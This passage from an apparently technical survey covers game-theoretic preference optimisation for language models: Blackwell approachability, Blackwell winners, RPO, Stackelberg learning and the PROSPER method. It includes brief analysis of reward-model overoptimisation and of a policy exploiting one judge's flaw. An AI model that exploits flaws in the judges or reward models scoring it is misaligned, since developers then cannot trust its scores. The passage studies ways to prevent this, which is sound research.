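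With lists, the converse fails. Abernethy and colleagues give an example in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the target is that the two numbers be equal. A player can guarantee this only by moving second. Similarly, in the two-criterion game, the target "at least 50% on both criteria" is response-satisfiable by copying the opponent's policy, but no single policy satisfies it.

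Blackwell's solution was to repeat the game. A set is approachable if a player who knows only the earlier rounds when choosing each move can bring its average payoff arbitrarily close to the set, whatever the opponent does. His theorem implies that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when it is response-satisfiable.

*Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) sets out the strategy behind the proof. In each round, the player does the following:

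1. It calculates its average payoff so far and finds the nearest point of $S$.
2. It draws a flat boundary through that point, at right angles to the line from there to the average. All of $S$ lies on the far side of the boundary from the average.
3. It plays a strategy whose expected payoff is on $S$'s side of the boundary, whatever the opponent does.

The third step needs the minimax theorem. A single weighted sum of a payoff's entries determines which side of a flat boundary it falls on, and a weighted sum of linear payoffs gives an ordinary game with a single-number payoff. Response-satisfiability ensures that the player could land on the right side when moving second, and Sion's theorem then guarantees a strategy that does so when moving first. Blackwell's theorem extends the minimax theorem to payoffs that are lists of numbers by applying it to one weighted sum at a time, with weights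 that change from round to round.

Each such step keeps the average from drifting away. If $d_t$ is the distance from $S$ after $t$ rounds, and no payoff is further than $B$ from the nearest point used in the second step, then

$$(t+1)^2 d_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; t^2 d_t^2 + B^2,$$

provided we count expected payoffs. After $T$ rounds, the distance is at most $B/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as for a typical no-regret algorithm. That is no coincidence, because Abernethy and colleagues prove that any approachability algorithm can be converted into a no-regret algorithm for linear payoffs, and the reverse.

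In the two-criterion game, Blackwell's strategy is to answer $a$ when the learner's average is below 50% on criterion 1 and $b$ when it is below 50% on criterion 2. Suppose the comparator guesses every move and always gives the other response. The learner then wins completely on one criterion and loses completely on the other, and the two criteria swap places in the next round. Both averages approach 50%, even though the learner scores 0% on one criterion in every round.

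A deployed language model cannot adapt in this way, because its policy stays fixed while its rivals respond to it. The learner's average policy in the repeated game is an even mixture, which guarantees only 25% against a fixed rival chosen afterwards. The average policy from self-play inherits the guarantee of the whole sequence when there is one criterion, but not when there are several, because the guarantee then depends on adjustments to the opponent that averaging removes.

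Copying the comparator also makes "at least 50% on every criterion" approachable for any set of preferences, as long as the learner can play whatever the comparator plays. When the learner can't copy, approaching several targets together can be impossible even if each is approachable alone. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) proves this with a pair of one-dimensional targets. A small model compared with a larger one could have this problem, because it may need one policy to match the larger model on accuracy and a different one to match it on style.

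### The Blackwell winner

Bhatia and colleagues point out that choosing between options by preference is usually a one-shot problem. They keep Blackwell's target set but not the repetition, and look for the single policy that stays as close to the target as possible. Let $P(\pi,\pi')$ be the list of $\pi$'s win rates against $\pi'$, one per criterion. A Blackwell winner is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(P(\pi,\pi'),\,S\big).$$

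The set $S$ must be convex, and if it contains a list of win rates, it must also contain every list that is at least as good on all criteria. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, a minimax winner has distance zero, so the two concepts are the same.

If the target is at least 50% on every criterion and distance is the largest shortfall on any one of them, the Blackwell winner is the policy whose lowest score across the criteria is highest. In the two-response example, that policy is the even mixture. Zhang and colleagues note that any common threshold above 50% gives the same winner, because raising it from 50% to 60%, for example, adds 10 points to every policy's shortfall and leaves their order unchanged.

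Different thresholds express different priorities. If the target is 50% on criterion 1 and only 30% on criterion 2, the winner plays $a$ 70% of the time. It secures 35% on the first criterion and 15% on the second, 15 points short on each. A target can also describe trade-offs. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate one for comfort and speed that requires at least 30% on each criterion and a total of at least 90%. In the two-response game, the total is always 100%, so only the 30% minimums can be missed, and the even mixture falls 5 points short of them.

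Someone has to choose the target, and the choice can matter as much as the preference data. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether this choice could be automated.

Finding the winner doesn't require the minimax theorem. The win rates are linear in the learner's policy, and the distance to a convex set is a convex function. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so the learner minimises a convex function over a compact set, and this problem always has a solution. As with one criterion, it is enough to check the learner's policy against single responses. If the goal is to maximise the win rate on the worst criterion, the problem is a linear program with one constraint for each pair of criterion and response, the same pairs over which the adversary mixes in the repaired game.

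### Why fixed weights can't replace it

Developers often combine criteria by adding them up with fixed weights. Bhatia and colleagues show that, for any such weights, the minimax winner of the weighted preferences is also a Blackwell winner when the target is a weighted win rate of at least 50%. However, some Blackwell winners are not minimax winners under any fixed weights.

In the two-response example, suppose criterion 1 has weight $w$ and criterion 2 has weight $1-w$. Then $a$ beats $b$ with probability $w$. The minimax winner always answers $a$ if $w$ is above 1/2 and always answers $b$ if $w$ is below 1/2. Either policy has a guaranteed win rate of 0% on its worst criterion. At exactly 1/2, the responses tie and every policy is a minimax winner, so the weighted preferences give no reason to prefer the even mixture.

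Giving more weight to whichever criterion the policy currently does badly on can avoid the problem, but then the weights are no longer fixed. In the repaired game, the adversary puts half its weight on each criterion overall, but always tests criterion 1 against $a$ and criterion 2 against $b$. Weights chosen before the comparator's response is known can't match each criterion to a different comparator in this way.

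Fixed weights still make sense for a developer who is willing to trade 10 points of brevity for 10 points of accuracy, whatever the starting levels. Such a developer has no reason to protect the worst criterion or to use the even mixture.

### How much data it takes

With $n$ responses and $k$ criteria, there are about $kn^2/2$ separate win rates to learn. Bhatia and colleagues assume that each observation is one noisy verdict on a random pair and a random criterion. They estimate every win rate by its observed frequency and solve the problem as if the estimates were exact. With distance measured by the largest shortfall, the number of verdicts needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result is of the order of

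$$\frac{n^2 k}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no other method needs substantially fewer verdicts in the worst case when the target is 50% on every criterion. For eight responses, ten criteria and an error of 5 points, the formula gives 256,000 verdicts for a single prompt, ignoring constants. One criterion would need a tenth of that. A human panel could hardly supply so many, and even with a model as judge, a developer would need some way to share information between prompts.

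The bound comes from a stability result. If every estimated win rate is within 3 points of the truth, the policy computed from the estimates is at most 6 points worse than the true Blackwell winner. With one criterion and antisymmetric estimates, the maximum loss would be 3 points. It doubles here because the value of the game also depends on the estimates, and the error in that value can add to the error in the policy.

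Some problems need fewer verdicts. Bhatia and colleagues show that, once there is enough data, the number needed grows with $n$ instead of $n^2$ for a single criterion on which each response beats half of the others 75% of the time and loses to the other half equally often. The minimax winner here gives all the responses equally often, so the errors in their estimated win rates largely cancel.

### The driving study, criterion by criterion

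Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea in the user study in which most subjects preferred a mixture of driving policies to policy C. They asked 50 subjects to compare the five basic policies in pairs, overall and on five criteria: which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide. C beat every other policy overall, with 57% to 75% of preferences. It was also the minimax winner under all nine sets of weights they tried, some of which they derived from the subjects' answers.

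They had fixed two target sets in advance. The first required at least 40% on collision risk, 20% on quickness and 30% on the other criteria. The second required at least 25% on every criterion and a total of 90% for aggressiveness and collision risk combined. C misses both targets because only 11% of subjects found it quicker than B, a policy built for speed. The Blackwell winner for the first target, R1, spreads its probability over all five policies, with about 30% each on C and E. The winner for the second, R2, plays E 65% of the time and C 31%.

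A second group of 41 subjects then compared the mixtures with the basic policies. R2 beat C, while R1 lost with 29% of the votes. The paper describes the test as C against R1, but the 14 votes it reports for C match the result for R2. Because the hypothesis required only that one of the two mixtures beat C, a standard correction doubles the $p$-value from 0.0298 to about 0.06.

The results on single criteria raise a more basic problem. The Blackwell winner assumes that a mixture's win rate on each criterion is the average of its parts' win rates. The first group's answers therefore predict how each mixture should have done against C:

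| Win rate against C | R1 predicted | R1 measured | R2 predicted | R2 measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 44% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 45% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 47% | 76% | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 44% | 32% | 45% | 59% |
| Overall | 40% | 29% | 42% | 66% |

With 41 subjects, a measured rate has a standard error of about 8 points. Several of the differences are more than 20 points, which is hard to explain by sampling error alone. The two groups were different people, which could explain part of the differences. But the obvious explanation is that changing driving style every few seconds itself affects how people judge a car, so their rating isn't the average of their ratings of the separate styles. If so, linearity fails on single criteria as well as overall.

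R2's win is therefore weak evidence for the method that produced it. Under the method's assumption, R2 should have lost to C on all five criteria and overall. Policy E also meets the first target without mixing, so that target had many solutions. The Blackwell criterion treats E and R1 as equally good for that target, yet 61% of subjects preferred E to R1.

When a language model draws one response per comparison, its win rate on each criterion is the probability-weighted average of its responses' win rates. Linearity therefore holds on each criterion, so the calculations in the two-response example apply, and no mixture of responses could repeat R2's success against a Condorcet winner. The reason to use a Blackwell winner for a language model is that the developer cares about the worst criterion for its own sake. The driving study doesn't test whether users also care about it for its own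 sake.

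## Which computations need the theorem

A developer who has to release a fixed policy wants the max-min policy, the one with the best worst case. Finding it is an ordinary optimisation problem, even when the max-min and min-max values differ. The minimax theorem is needed when an algorithm solves the min-max problem instead because that order is easier.

### The shape of the worst case

Let $c$ stand for everything the adversary chooses, such as a rival policy and a criterion. Let $f(\pi, c)$ be the learner's payoff and $V(\pi) = \min_c f(\pi, c)$ its worst case. Suppose that $f$ is concave in $\pi$ for every $c$. If $\pi$ mixes $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, then

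$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_c\big[\lambda f(\pi_1,c) + (1-\lambda) f(\pi_2,c)\big] \;\ge\; \lambda V(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)V(\pi_2).$$

The second inequality holds because an adversary that must use the same $c$ against both policies can't lower the value more than one that picks a separate $c$ for each. So $V$ is concave too, and a policy that no small change improves is the best policy overall.

The argument holds for any set of adversary options, such as three models that competitors have already released or all the policies that one network can produce. The learner's policy class, however, must be convex. The argument also holds for several criteria, because the lowest of several win rates is concave in the learner's policy.

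In the two-criterion example, $a$ always beats $b$ on criterion 1 and $b$ always beats $a$ on criterion 2. If the learner plays $a$ with probability $p$, the linear program for the best worst case is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } v \text{ subject to}\quad
& \tfrac{p}{2} \ge v && \text{(criterion 1, rival } a)\\
& \tfrac{1+p}{2} \ge v && \text{(criterion 1, rival } b)\\
& 1-\tfrac{p}{2} \ge v && \text{(criterion 2, rival } a)\\
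& \tfrac{1-p}{2} \ge v && \text{(criterion 2, rival } b)
\end{aligned}$$

with $p$ between 0 and 1. Adding the first and last constraints gives $\tfrac12 \ge 2v$, so $v$ is at most 1/4, and $p = 1/2$ reaches it. The other two left-hand sides are never below 1/2, so those constraints have no effect. Nothing in the program depends on what the learner could get by moving second.

A developer can compute a policy's worst case without the minimax theorem, but the theorem guarantees a short proof that the best policy is optimal. Giving the first and last constraints equal weight proved that no policy can do better than 1/4. These weights are the adversary's best mixture when it can draw the criterion and the response together. Weights that prove the optimal bound always exist by the duality theorem of linear programming, which is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem.

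### Learning against best responses

When the linear program is too large, the learner can improve its policy in rounds. In round $t$, the adversary finds the reply $c_t$ that gives the current policy $\pi_t$ its lowest payoff. The learner then updates with a no-regret algorithm, treating $c_t$ as that round's opponent. The regret $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ is defined as in self-play, with $f(\pi,c_t)$ as the payoff in round $t$.

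Let $\bar\pi$ be the average policy and $\pi^*$ a policy with the best worst case. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
V(\bar\pi) &\ge \frac1T\sum_t V(\pi_t) && \text{because } V \text{ is concave}\\
&= \frac1T\sum_t f(\pi_t,c_t) && \text{because } c_t \text{ is a best response}\\
&\ge \frac1T\sum_t f(\pi^*,c_t) - \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T} && \text{by the definition of regret}\\
&\ge V(\pi^*) - \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T} && \text{because no reply takes } \pi^* \text{ below its worst case.}
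\end{aligned}$$

The average policy's worst case is therefore within $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ of the best possible. The self-play proof uses antisymmetry to fix the payoff at 1/2 in every round. This proof uses the best response instead, so the best worst case can have any value.

Suppose the learner in the two-criterion game starts by playing $a$ 80% of the time and updates with Hedge at a step size of 0.2. The worst reply for the learner is for the adversary to answer $b$ and test criterion 2, which favours $b$, so the learner shifts towards $b$. After 14 rounds the learner plays $a$ just under half the time, and the adversary switches to answering $a$ and testing criterion 1. From then on, the learner's policy moves back and forth across the even mixture and secures at least 23.9% in every round. The average policy secures 23.4% over 100 rounds and 24.4% over 1,000 rounds. From the same start,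 self-play that scored each response by its own worst criterion would drift towards always answering $a$, which secures nothing.

A developer can deploy a single version instead of the average. The last three lines of the proof show that the versions' worst cases average at least $V(\pi^*) - \mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, so at least one version does that well. The adversary has already computed each version's worst case, so the developer can keep the best one. In the example, that version guarantees 24.8%. Self-play doesn't provide these worst-case values, because it scores each policy against itself, and that score is always 1/2.

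If the adversary plays each reply as often as it came up in training, no policy can score more than $V(\pi^*) + \mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ against it on average. In the first 100 rounds of the example, the reply on criterion 2 came up 57 times and the reply on criterion 1 came up 43 times, and the split approaches half and half with more rounds. When an adversary can randomise over its options in this way, the argument proves the minimax theorem instead of assuming it.

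### The cost of the inner problem

The drawback is having to solve the adversary's problem in every round. With 8 responses and 10 criteria, this requires comparing 80 win rates. Choosing the rival and the criterion together adds little difficulty, because the payoff on any one criterion is linear in the rival's policy. The adversary can solve the problem for each criterion separately and keep the lowest result.

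For a language model, computing the best response under even one criterion requires searching through all possible responses or training a new adversary for each update. Zhang and colleagues call this infeasible at the scale of today's foundation models, and PROSPER avoids the search with its KL penalty.

An approximate reply may be enough. If the reply in round $t$ leaves the learner up to $\varepsilon_t$ above its true worst case, the bound in the second line of the proof weakens by $\varepsilon_t$, and the final guarantee falls by at most the average of these errors. An adversary that misses by 10 points in one round out of ten lowers the guarantee by at most one point. It is worse if the search misses the same strong response in every round. If that response beats the policy 90% of the time, training won't correct the weakness, and the recorded worst cases won't include it.

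### A worst case over reward functions

Some methods that guard against errors in a reward model need the minimax theorem. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it can give high scores to unfamiliar responses that people would dislike. A policy trained on those scores learns to produce such responses, which is called overoptimisation.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let an adversary choose the reward function. For one prompt, they look for the policy that solves

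$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb E_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(y_0)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $L(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, which measures how badly $r$ fits the recorded comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the policy's reward relative to that fit. The adversary chooses a reward function that makes the policy score poorly, but the loss penalizes reward functions that contradict the data. The objective includes a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. In the experiments, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ represents the preferred responses in the dataset.

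In this order, the adversary would have to fit a new reward function to every version of the policy. If the reward function comes first, the policy's best reply is the usual RLHF solution, $\pi_r(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}/Z_r$, where $Z_r$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best reply earns an expected reward, net of its KL penalty, of $\tau\log Z_r$. Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves

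$$\tau\log Z_r - r(y_0) = -\tau\log\frac{\pi_r(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)},$$

averaged over baseline responses. The reference policy's part is a constant, so the whole problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\Big\{-\eta\tau\,\mathbb E_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[\log\pi(y_0)] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the loss for ordinary fine-tuning on the baseline's responses, and the second is the DPO loss. The calculation no longer needs an adversary or a separate reward model. This method, called Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), takes no more computation than DPO when the baseline is the preferred responses, because DPO already computes their log-probabilities.

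Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first beats the second. DPO can minimise its loss by never giving the second response, even if it gives the third, which is the worst, half the time. The extra term in RPO raises the probability of the first response, so RPO always gives that one.

### The conditions for the swap

The guarantee against overoptimisation belongs to the max-min problem, while RPO solves the min-max problem. The proof that the two share a policy has two steps. First, the values must be equal, which Liu, Lu and colleagues derive from a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. It requires:

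- a compact set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions, on which the objective is continuous;
- an objective that is "convex-like" in the reward function, so that for any two reward functions and any weights, $\mathcal R$ contains a third that is at least as good for the adversary as the weighted average of the two, whatever the policy;
- an objective that has the corresponding concave property in the policy.

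Any convex set of reward functions meets the second condition, because the reward enters the objective linearly and the loss $L$ is convex. The policy class meets the third condition. It contains every policy that uses only responses possible under the reference policy.

Second, the best reply must be unique. Let $\hat r$ solve the min-max problem and $\hat\pi$ the max-min problem. When the two problems have equal values, $\hat\pi$ is a best reply to $\hat r$. The KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the policy, so $\hat r$ has only one best reply. RPO's policy is a best reply to $\hat r$, so it must be $\hat\pi$.

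The argument needs both equal values and a unique best reply. The three-group game without a KL penalty has equal values, but every response wins half the time against the minimax winner. Always answering $c$ is therefore a best reply to it, although $c$ wins only 25% against $b$. In the two-criterion game, the values differ. Every comparator solves the min-max problem, and the learner's only best reply is to copy the comparator, so solving that problem can return the policy that always answers $a$.

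The same failure can occur with reward functions. Suppose $\mathcal R$ contains only two functions, one assigning a reward of 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, and the other the reverse. Raters have split evenly between $a$ and $b$, so both functions fit equally well. With a uniform reference policy, the max-min policy mixes the responses evenly and has an expected reward of 0.5 under either function. In the min-max problem, the adversary chooses one of the functions. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best reply gives the response that function rates higher more than 99.99% of the time, so its expected reward under the other function is almost 0. If $\mathcal R$ also contained all mixtures of the two functions, the adversary would choose their average, which rates $a$ and $b$ equally, and the best reply would be the even mixture.

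RPO trains a network, and the reward functions that its policies represent need not form a convex set. The equivalence is therefore exact only for an idealised class. A large network may come close to such a class, but the theorem doesn't establish how close.

When the conditions hold, the policy's average true reward falls short of any competing policy's by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The data must cover the competing policy's responses well, but need not cover every possible response. The constant multiplying $1/\sqrt N$ is large because it includes a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$ for rewards between 0 and $R$, which is over 22,000 at $R = 5$. The theorem also assumes that a true reward function exists, so it doesn't apply to cyclic preferences.

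Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two series of models with around 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge on 150 held-out prompts per series, RPO beat DPO 56% and 54% of the time. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is strong. On AlpacaEval 2, RPO's length-corrected score was 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% in one series, and 15.5% against 15.4% in the other. They also report that preferred responses stayed more probable under RPO than under DPO during training. But RPO's extra term rewards this, so it isn't independent evidence that RPO overoptimises less.

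Ahmed, Wang and Wang also optimise for the worst reward function in a set that depends on the data, and show that fine-tuning an existing DPO model produces the robust policy.

### A Follower that sees the response

Other methods keep the learner as the first mover. In Stackelberg learning, the Leader writes a response and the Follower sees it before replying. Pásztor and colleagues apply a KL penalty to each player, with weights $\tau_L$ and $\tau_F$, and prove that the game then has a unique solution if the Leader's reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

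Its form is easy to work out. Once the Follower has seen $y$, its problem is the usual KL-penalised one, and substituting its best reply gives the Leader a reward of

$$R(y) = -\tau_F\log\mathbb E_{y'\sim\omega_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{-P(y\text{ beats }y')/\tau_F}\Big],$$

where $\omega_{\text{ref}}$ is the Follower's reference policy. This is a softened version of $y$'s worst-case win rate. The Leader therefore faces an RLHF problem in which each response has a single reward, so its rewards can't form a cycle even when the preferences do. In the three-group example with uniform reference policies and $\tau_F = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.47 for $a$, 0.44 for $b$ and 0.35 for $c$. With $\tau_L = 0.1$, the Leader answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ about 50%, 35% and 15% of the time.

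The training algorithm updates both players at the same time with gradient steps, instead of solving the Follower's problem in every round. The Follower takes larger steps (five times larger in the best setting) so that it stays close to its best reply. As with self-play, the known guarantee covers only the average policies and doesn't extend to neural networks.

Keeping the order also helps a user who rejects an answer and asks for another. Without penalties, the Leader in the three-group example always answers $a$, and the Follower replies to $a$ with $c$ and to $c$ with $b$. After two answers, 65% of raters have seen their favourite, and after three, all of them have. With repeated draws from the minimax winner, the figures are about 55% after two answers and 69% after three.

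In their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to play both Leader and Follower. As Follower, it received a prompt to improve the previous answer. The Follower beat a Nash-MD model 59% of the time and its own Leader 60.5%. The same preference model trained the policies and judged them, so these figures may overstate how good all the trained models are. The Follower also improved answers from models it hadn't trained with, beating the Nash-MD model's first answers 60% of the time. When the Nash-MD model tried to improve its own answers, the new answers beat the first ones only 49% of the time, so prompting a model to improve an answer isn't enough without training it to do so.

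With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results depend on the measure. On AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, the Follower scored 44.6%, the Leader 35.0% and a DPO model trained from the same starting point 33.4%. Without the correction, the DPO model led with 40.2%, against 34.5% for the Follower and 25.6% for the Leader. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the Follower scored 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%.

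### Pessimism about the preference function

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) take a worst-case approach to a preference function learned from a fixed dataset. They first fit the function $\hat P$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. They then form the set of candidate functions whose predictions on the dataset are close enough to $\hat P$'s. This set contains the true function with high probability. The learner commits to a policy, and the adversary chooses a rival policy and a function from the set. Both policies are subject to a KL penalty.

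Each plausible function plays the same role as a criterion. Suppose $a$ always beats $b$ under one plausible function and $b$ always beats $a$ under another. Without KL penalties, this is the two-criterion game, with values of 1/4 and 1/2. Adding all the mixtures of the two functions doesn't close the gap, although it did for reward functions. The payoff now multiplies two of the adversary's choices together, so it isn't convex in them jointly. The swap that produces RPO is therefore unavailable in general.

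The guarantee doesn't need it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the chosen policy and $\pi^*$ the equilibrium policy under the true preferences. Because the true function is one of the candidates, $\hat\pi$ does at least as well in reality as in its pessimistic estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the one for $\pi^*$, since $\hat\pi$ has the highest. And if the data cover $\pi^*$ well, the plausible functions nearly agree about it, so its estimate is close to its true worst-case score of 1/2. Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

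$$4\sqrt{\frac{2C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidate functions before any are ruled out, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover $\pi^*$ against its possible rivals. With a million candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, getting within 5 points takes about 215,000 comparisons, and the number grows in proportion to $C$.

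For language models, $C$ is probably enormous. Ye and colleagues cite a training run that made the policy's responses, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (72 billion) times as likely as they were under the starting model. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one meant to supply training data for the other. Both figures suggest that a fixed dataset misses most of what a trained policy might write, though neither measures $C$ directly. Ye and colleagues also study an online version that collects new comparisons during training.

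Experiments by Ye and colleagues support learning a preference function instead of a reward. They trained a pairwise preference model and a Bradley-Terry model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. The preference model reached 94.8% accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard test for reward models, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley-Terry model, and the two differed little on the other parts. These results are not evidence for the pessimistic algorithm. Liu, Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to implement the algorithms of Ye and colleagues efficiently.

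### Several plausible judges

A developer can replace the set of plausible functions with a few trained judges. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) proposes pessimistic objectives that are provably robust to overoptimisation, and two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO. Zhang and colleagues describe the approach as optimising against multiple judges, because any one judge may generalise poorly to unfamiliar responses. The learner again commits first. In the inner problem, a formula replaces the search for the worst comparator. The method then replaces the exact problem with an easier one, called a variational relaxation, which makes it practical for large models.

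This caution does little harm where the judges nearly agree, because small differences in win rates barely affect the minimax winner's guarantee. Where they disagree, the result depends on which rivals the adversary can use. Suppose an answer exploits a flaw in the first judge, which prefers it to an ordinary answer 90% of the time, while the second judge prefers it only 20% of the time. The policy with the best worst case never uses the exploit if the rival always gives the ordinary answer, but uses it 57% of the time if the rival can use it too. Otherwise, the adversary could pick the first judge and win with the exploit. Optimizing for the worst case over judges can therefore encourage a policy to exploit a judge's flaw, which it was meant to prevent.

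A KL penalty on the rival helps if the exploit is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces the exploit once in 1,000 tries and the penalty weight is 0.1, the policy with the best worst case uses it less than 1% of the time, even if that policy has no penalty itself.

Zhang and colleagues implemented a baseline similar to Gupta and colleagues' algorithm and found that it did worse than PROSPER. Both penalise the comparator but handle the remaining optimisation differently, so the result is evidence about that difference, not about whether the learner should commit first.

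## PROSPER: a worst-case policy for several criteria without the theorem

A learner that trains against its worst rival on its worst criterion gets a guarantee without the minimax theorem, but it must search for that rival again after every update. PROSPER, short for PReference-based Optimization with a Single Player over Entire Rubrics, replaces the search with a formula. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula by penalizing the rival's KL divergence from the reference policy.

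### Three choices and one penalty

For one prompt, the learner first chooses a policy $\pi$. The adversary then chooses weights $w$ on the criteria, which add up to 1, and a comparator $\pi'$. The learner's score is

$$V(\pi) = \min_{w}\,\min_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_k w_k P_k(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner is the policy with the highest $V$. With many prompts, we average $V$ over them, and the adversary can pick different weights for each one. Two prompts can therefore have checklists of different lengths.

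A score of 0.45 doesn't mean that the policy wins 45% of the time against every rival, because $V$ includes the comparator's penalty. It means that

$$P_k(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') \;\ge\; V(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad \text{for every rival } \pi' \text{ and criterion } k.$$

The guarantee weakens as the rival gets further from the reference policy. When criteria conflict, the best possible $V$ can be below 1/2, and the winner then loses to some nearby rivals on some criterion. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result a little when they describe the winner as preferred to all other policies in its neighbourhood on every criterion.

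### A formula for the comparator

Fix the learner's policy and the weights, and let $c(y') = \sum_k w_k P_k(\pi \text{ beats } y')$ be the learner's weighted win rate against a response $y'$. The comparator wants this to be low but pays for leaving the reference policy. This is the KL-penalised problem from RLHF with $-c(y')$ as the reward, so its solution has the same form:

$$\pi'_w(y') = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{-c(y')/\beta}}{Z(w,\pi)}, \qquad Z(w,\pi) = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{-c(y')/\beta}.$$

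The comparator favours responses that beat the learner, in proportion to how often the reference policy already writes them. If we substitute this reply into the penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ becomes $-\beta\log Z$ minus the comparator's average of $c$. That average is also the win-rate part of the score, so the two cancel and leave

$$V(\pi) = \min_w\big[-\beta \log Z(w,\pi)\big].$$

$Z$ is an average over the reference policy's responses. A developer can estimate it by sampling from that policy, without ever training a comparator.

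### One criterion at a time

Zhang and colleagues show that $-\beta\log Z$ is concave in the weights. A concave function on a set of weights always has its minimum at a corner, where one criterion has all the weight. The same conclusion follows more directly from the original problem. For any fixed comparator, the score is a weighted average of win rates, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the lowest. Both minimisations belong to the adversary, and swapping two minimisations needs no theorem. Therefore

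$$V(\pi) = \min_k\big[-\beta\log Z_k(\pi)\big],$$

where $Z_k$ is $Z$ with all the weight on criterion $k$. With ten checklist items, the adversary's whole problem is to calculate ten numbers for each prompt and keep the smallest.

Enumeration works because a set of weights on ten criteria has only ten corners. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary that chooses both the rival policy and the preference function, which can be any function within a fixed KL limit of an estimate. The same formula eliminates the rival policy, and the remaining objective is again concave in the preference function. But the limit applies to all pairs of responses together, so the set of allowed functions has a curved boundary and no finite list of corners. Minimising a concave function over such sets is NP-hard in general, so no known method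 solves every case in reasonable time.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an easier game with four players. The fourth player sets a penalty weight on departures from the estimate, which replaces the fixed budget. Apart from a small truncation error, the easier game's value is never above the original's, so it is a safe estimate. It is too low by at most the budget times the smallest permitted weight. Their result requires a weight of at least $1/(4\tau)$, where $\tau$ is their KL weight. At $\tau = 0.1$ the smallest penalty weight is 2.5, so a budget of 0.01, enough to move one evenly matched pair to about 57–43, allows an error of 2.5 points. PROSPER has no such error because it uses only a short list of criteria and treats their win rates as known.

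In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the adversary chooses weights on several objectives, and there is no rival policy. The model takes the weights as an input, so it can adapt its answers to them. The learner therefore moves second, whereas in PROSPER it commits before the adversary picks the criterion.

### Updating the policy

For each choice of criterion and comparator, the learner's score is linear in its policy, so $V$, like the other worst cases, is concave. Its gradient tells the learner which responses to make more likely. Where a single criterion $k$ is the worst, the entry for response $z$ is

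$$g(z) = \frac{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{-P_k(\pi\text{ beats }y')/\beta}\,P_k(z \text{ beats } y')}{Z_k(\pi)} = P_k(z \text{ beats } \pi'_k),$$

where $\pi'_k$ is the comparator's reply on that criterion. The gradient is therefore the win rate of $z$ on the worst criterion against the worst comparator. Self-play scores a response by its win rate against the current policy, so PROSPER changes the opponent and the criterion but keeps the idea of a score that moves with training.

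The exact update would be Hedge, with $g(z)$ as the score. As in Direct Nash Optimization, comparing two responses removes the need to rescale every probability. PROSPER then trains the network by regression, using a method called REBEL that Gao and colleagues published in 2024. It minimises

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_t(z)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(z')}{\pi_t(z')}\right] - \big[g(z) - g(z')\big]\right)^2,$$

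where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $z$ comes from the current policy $\pi_t$ and $z'$ from the reference policy. One round works as follows:

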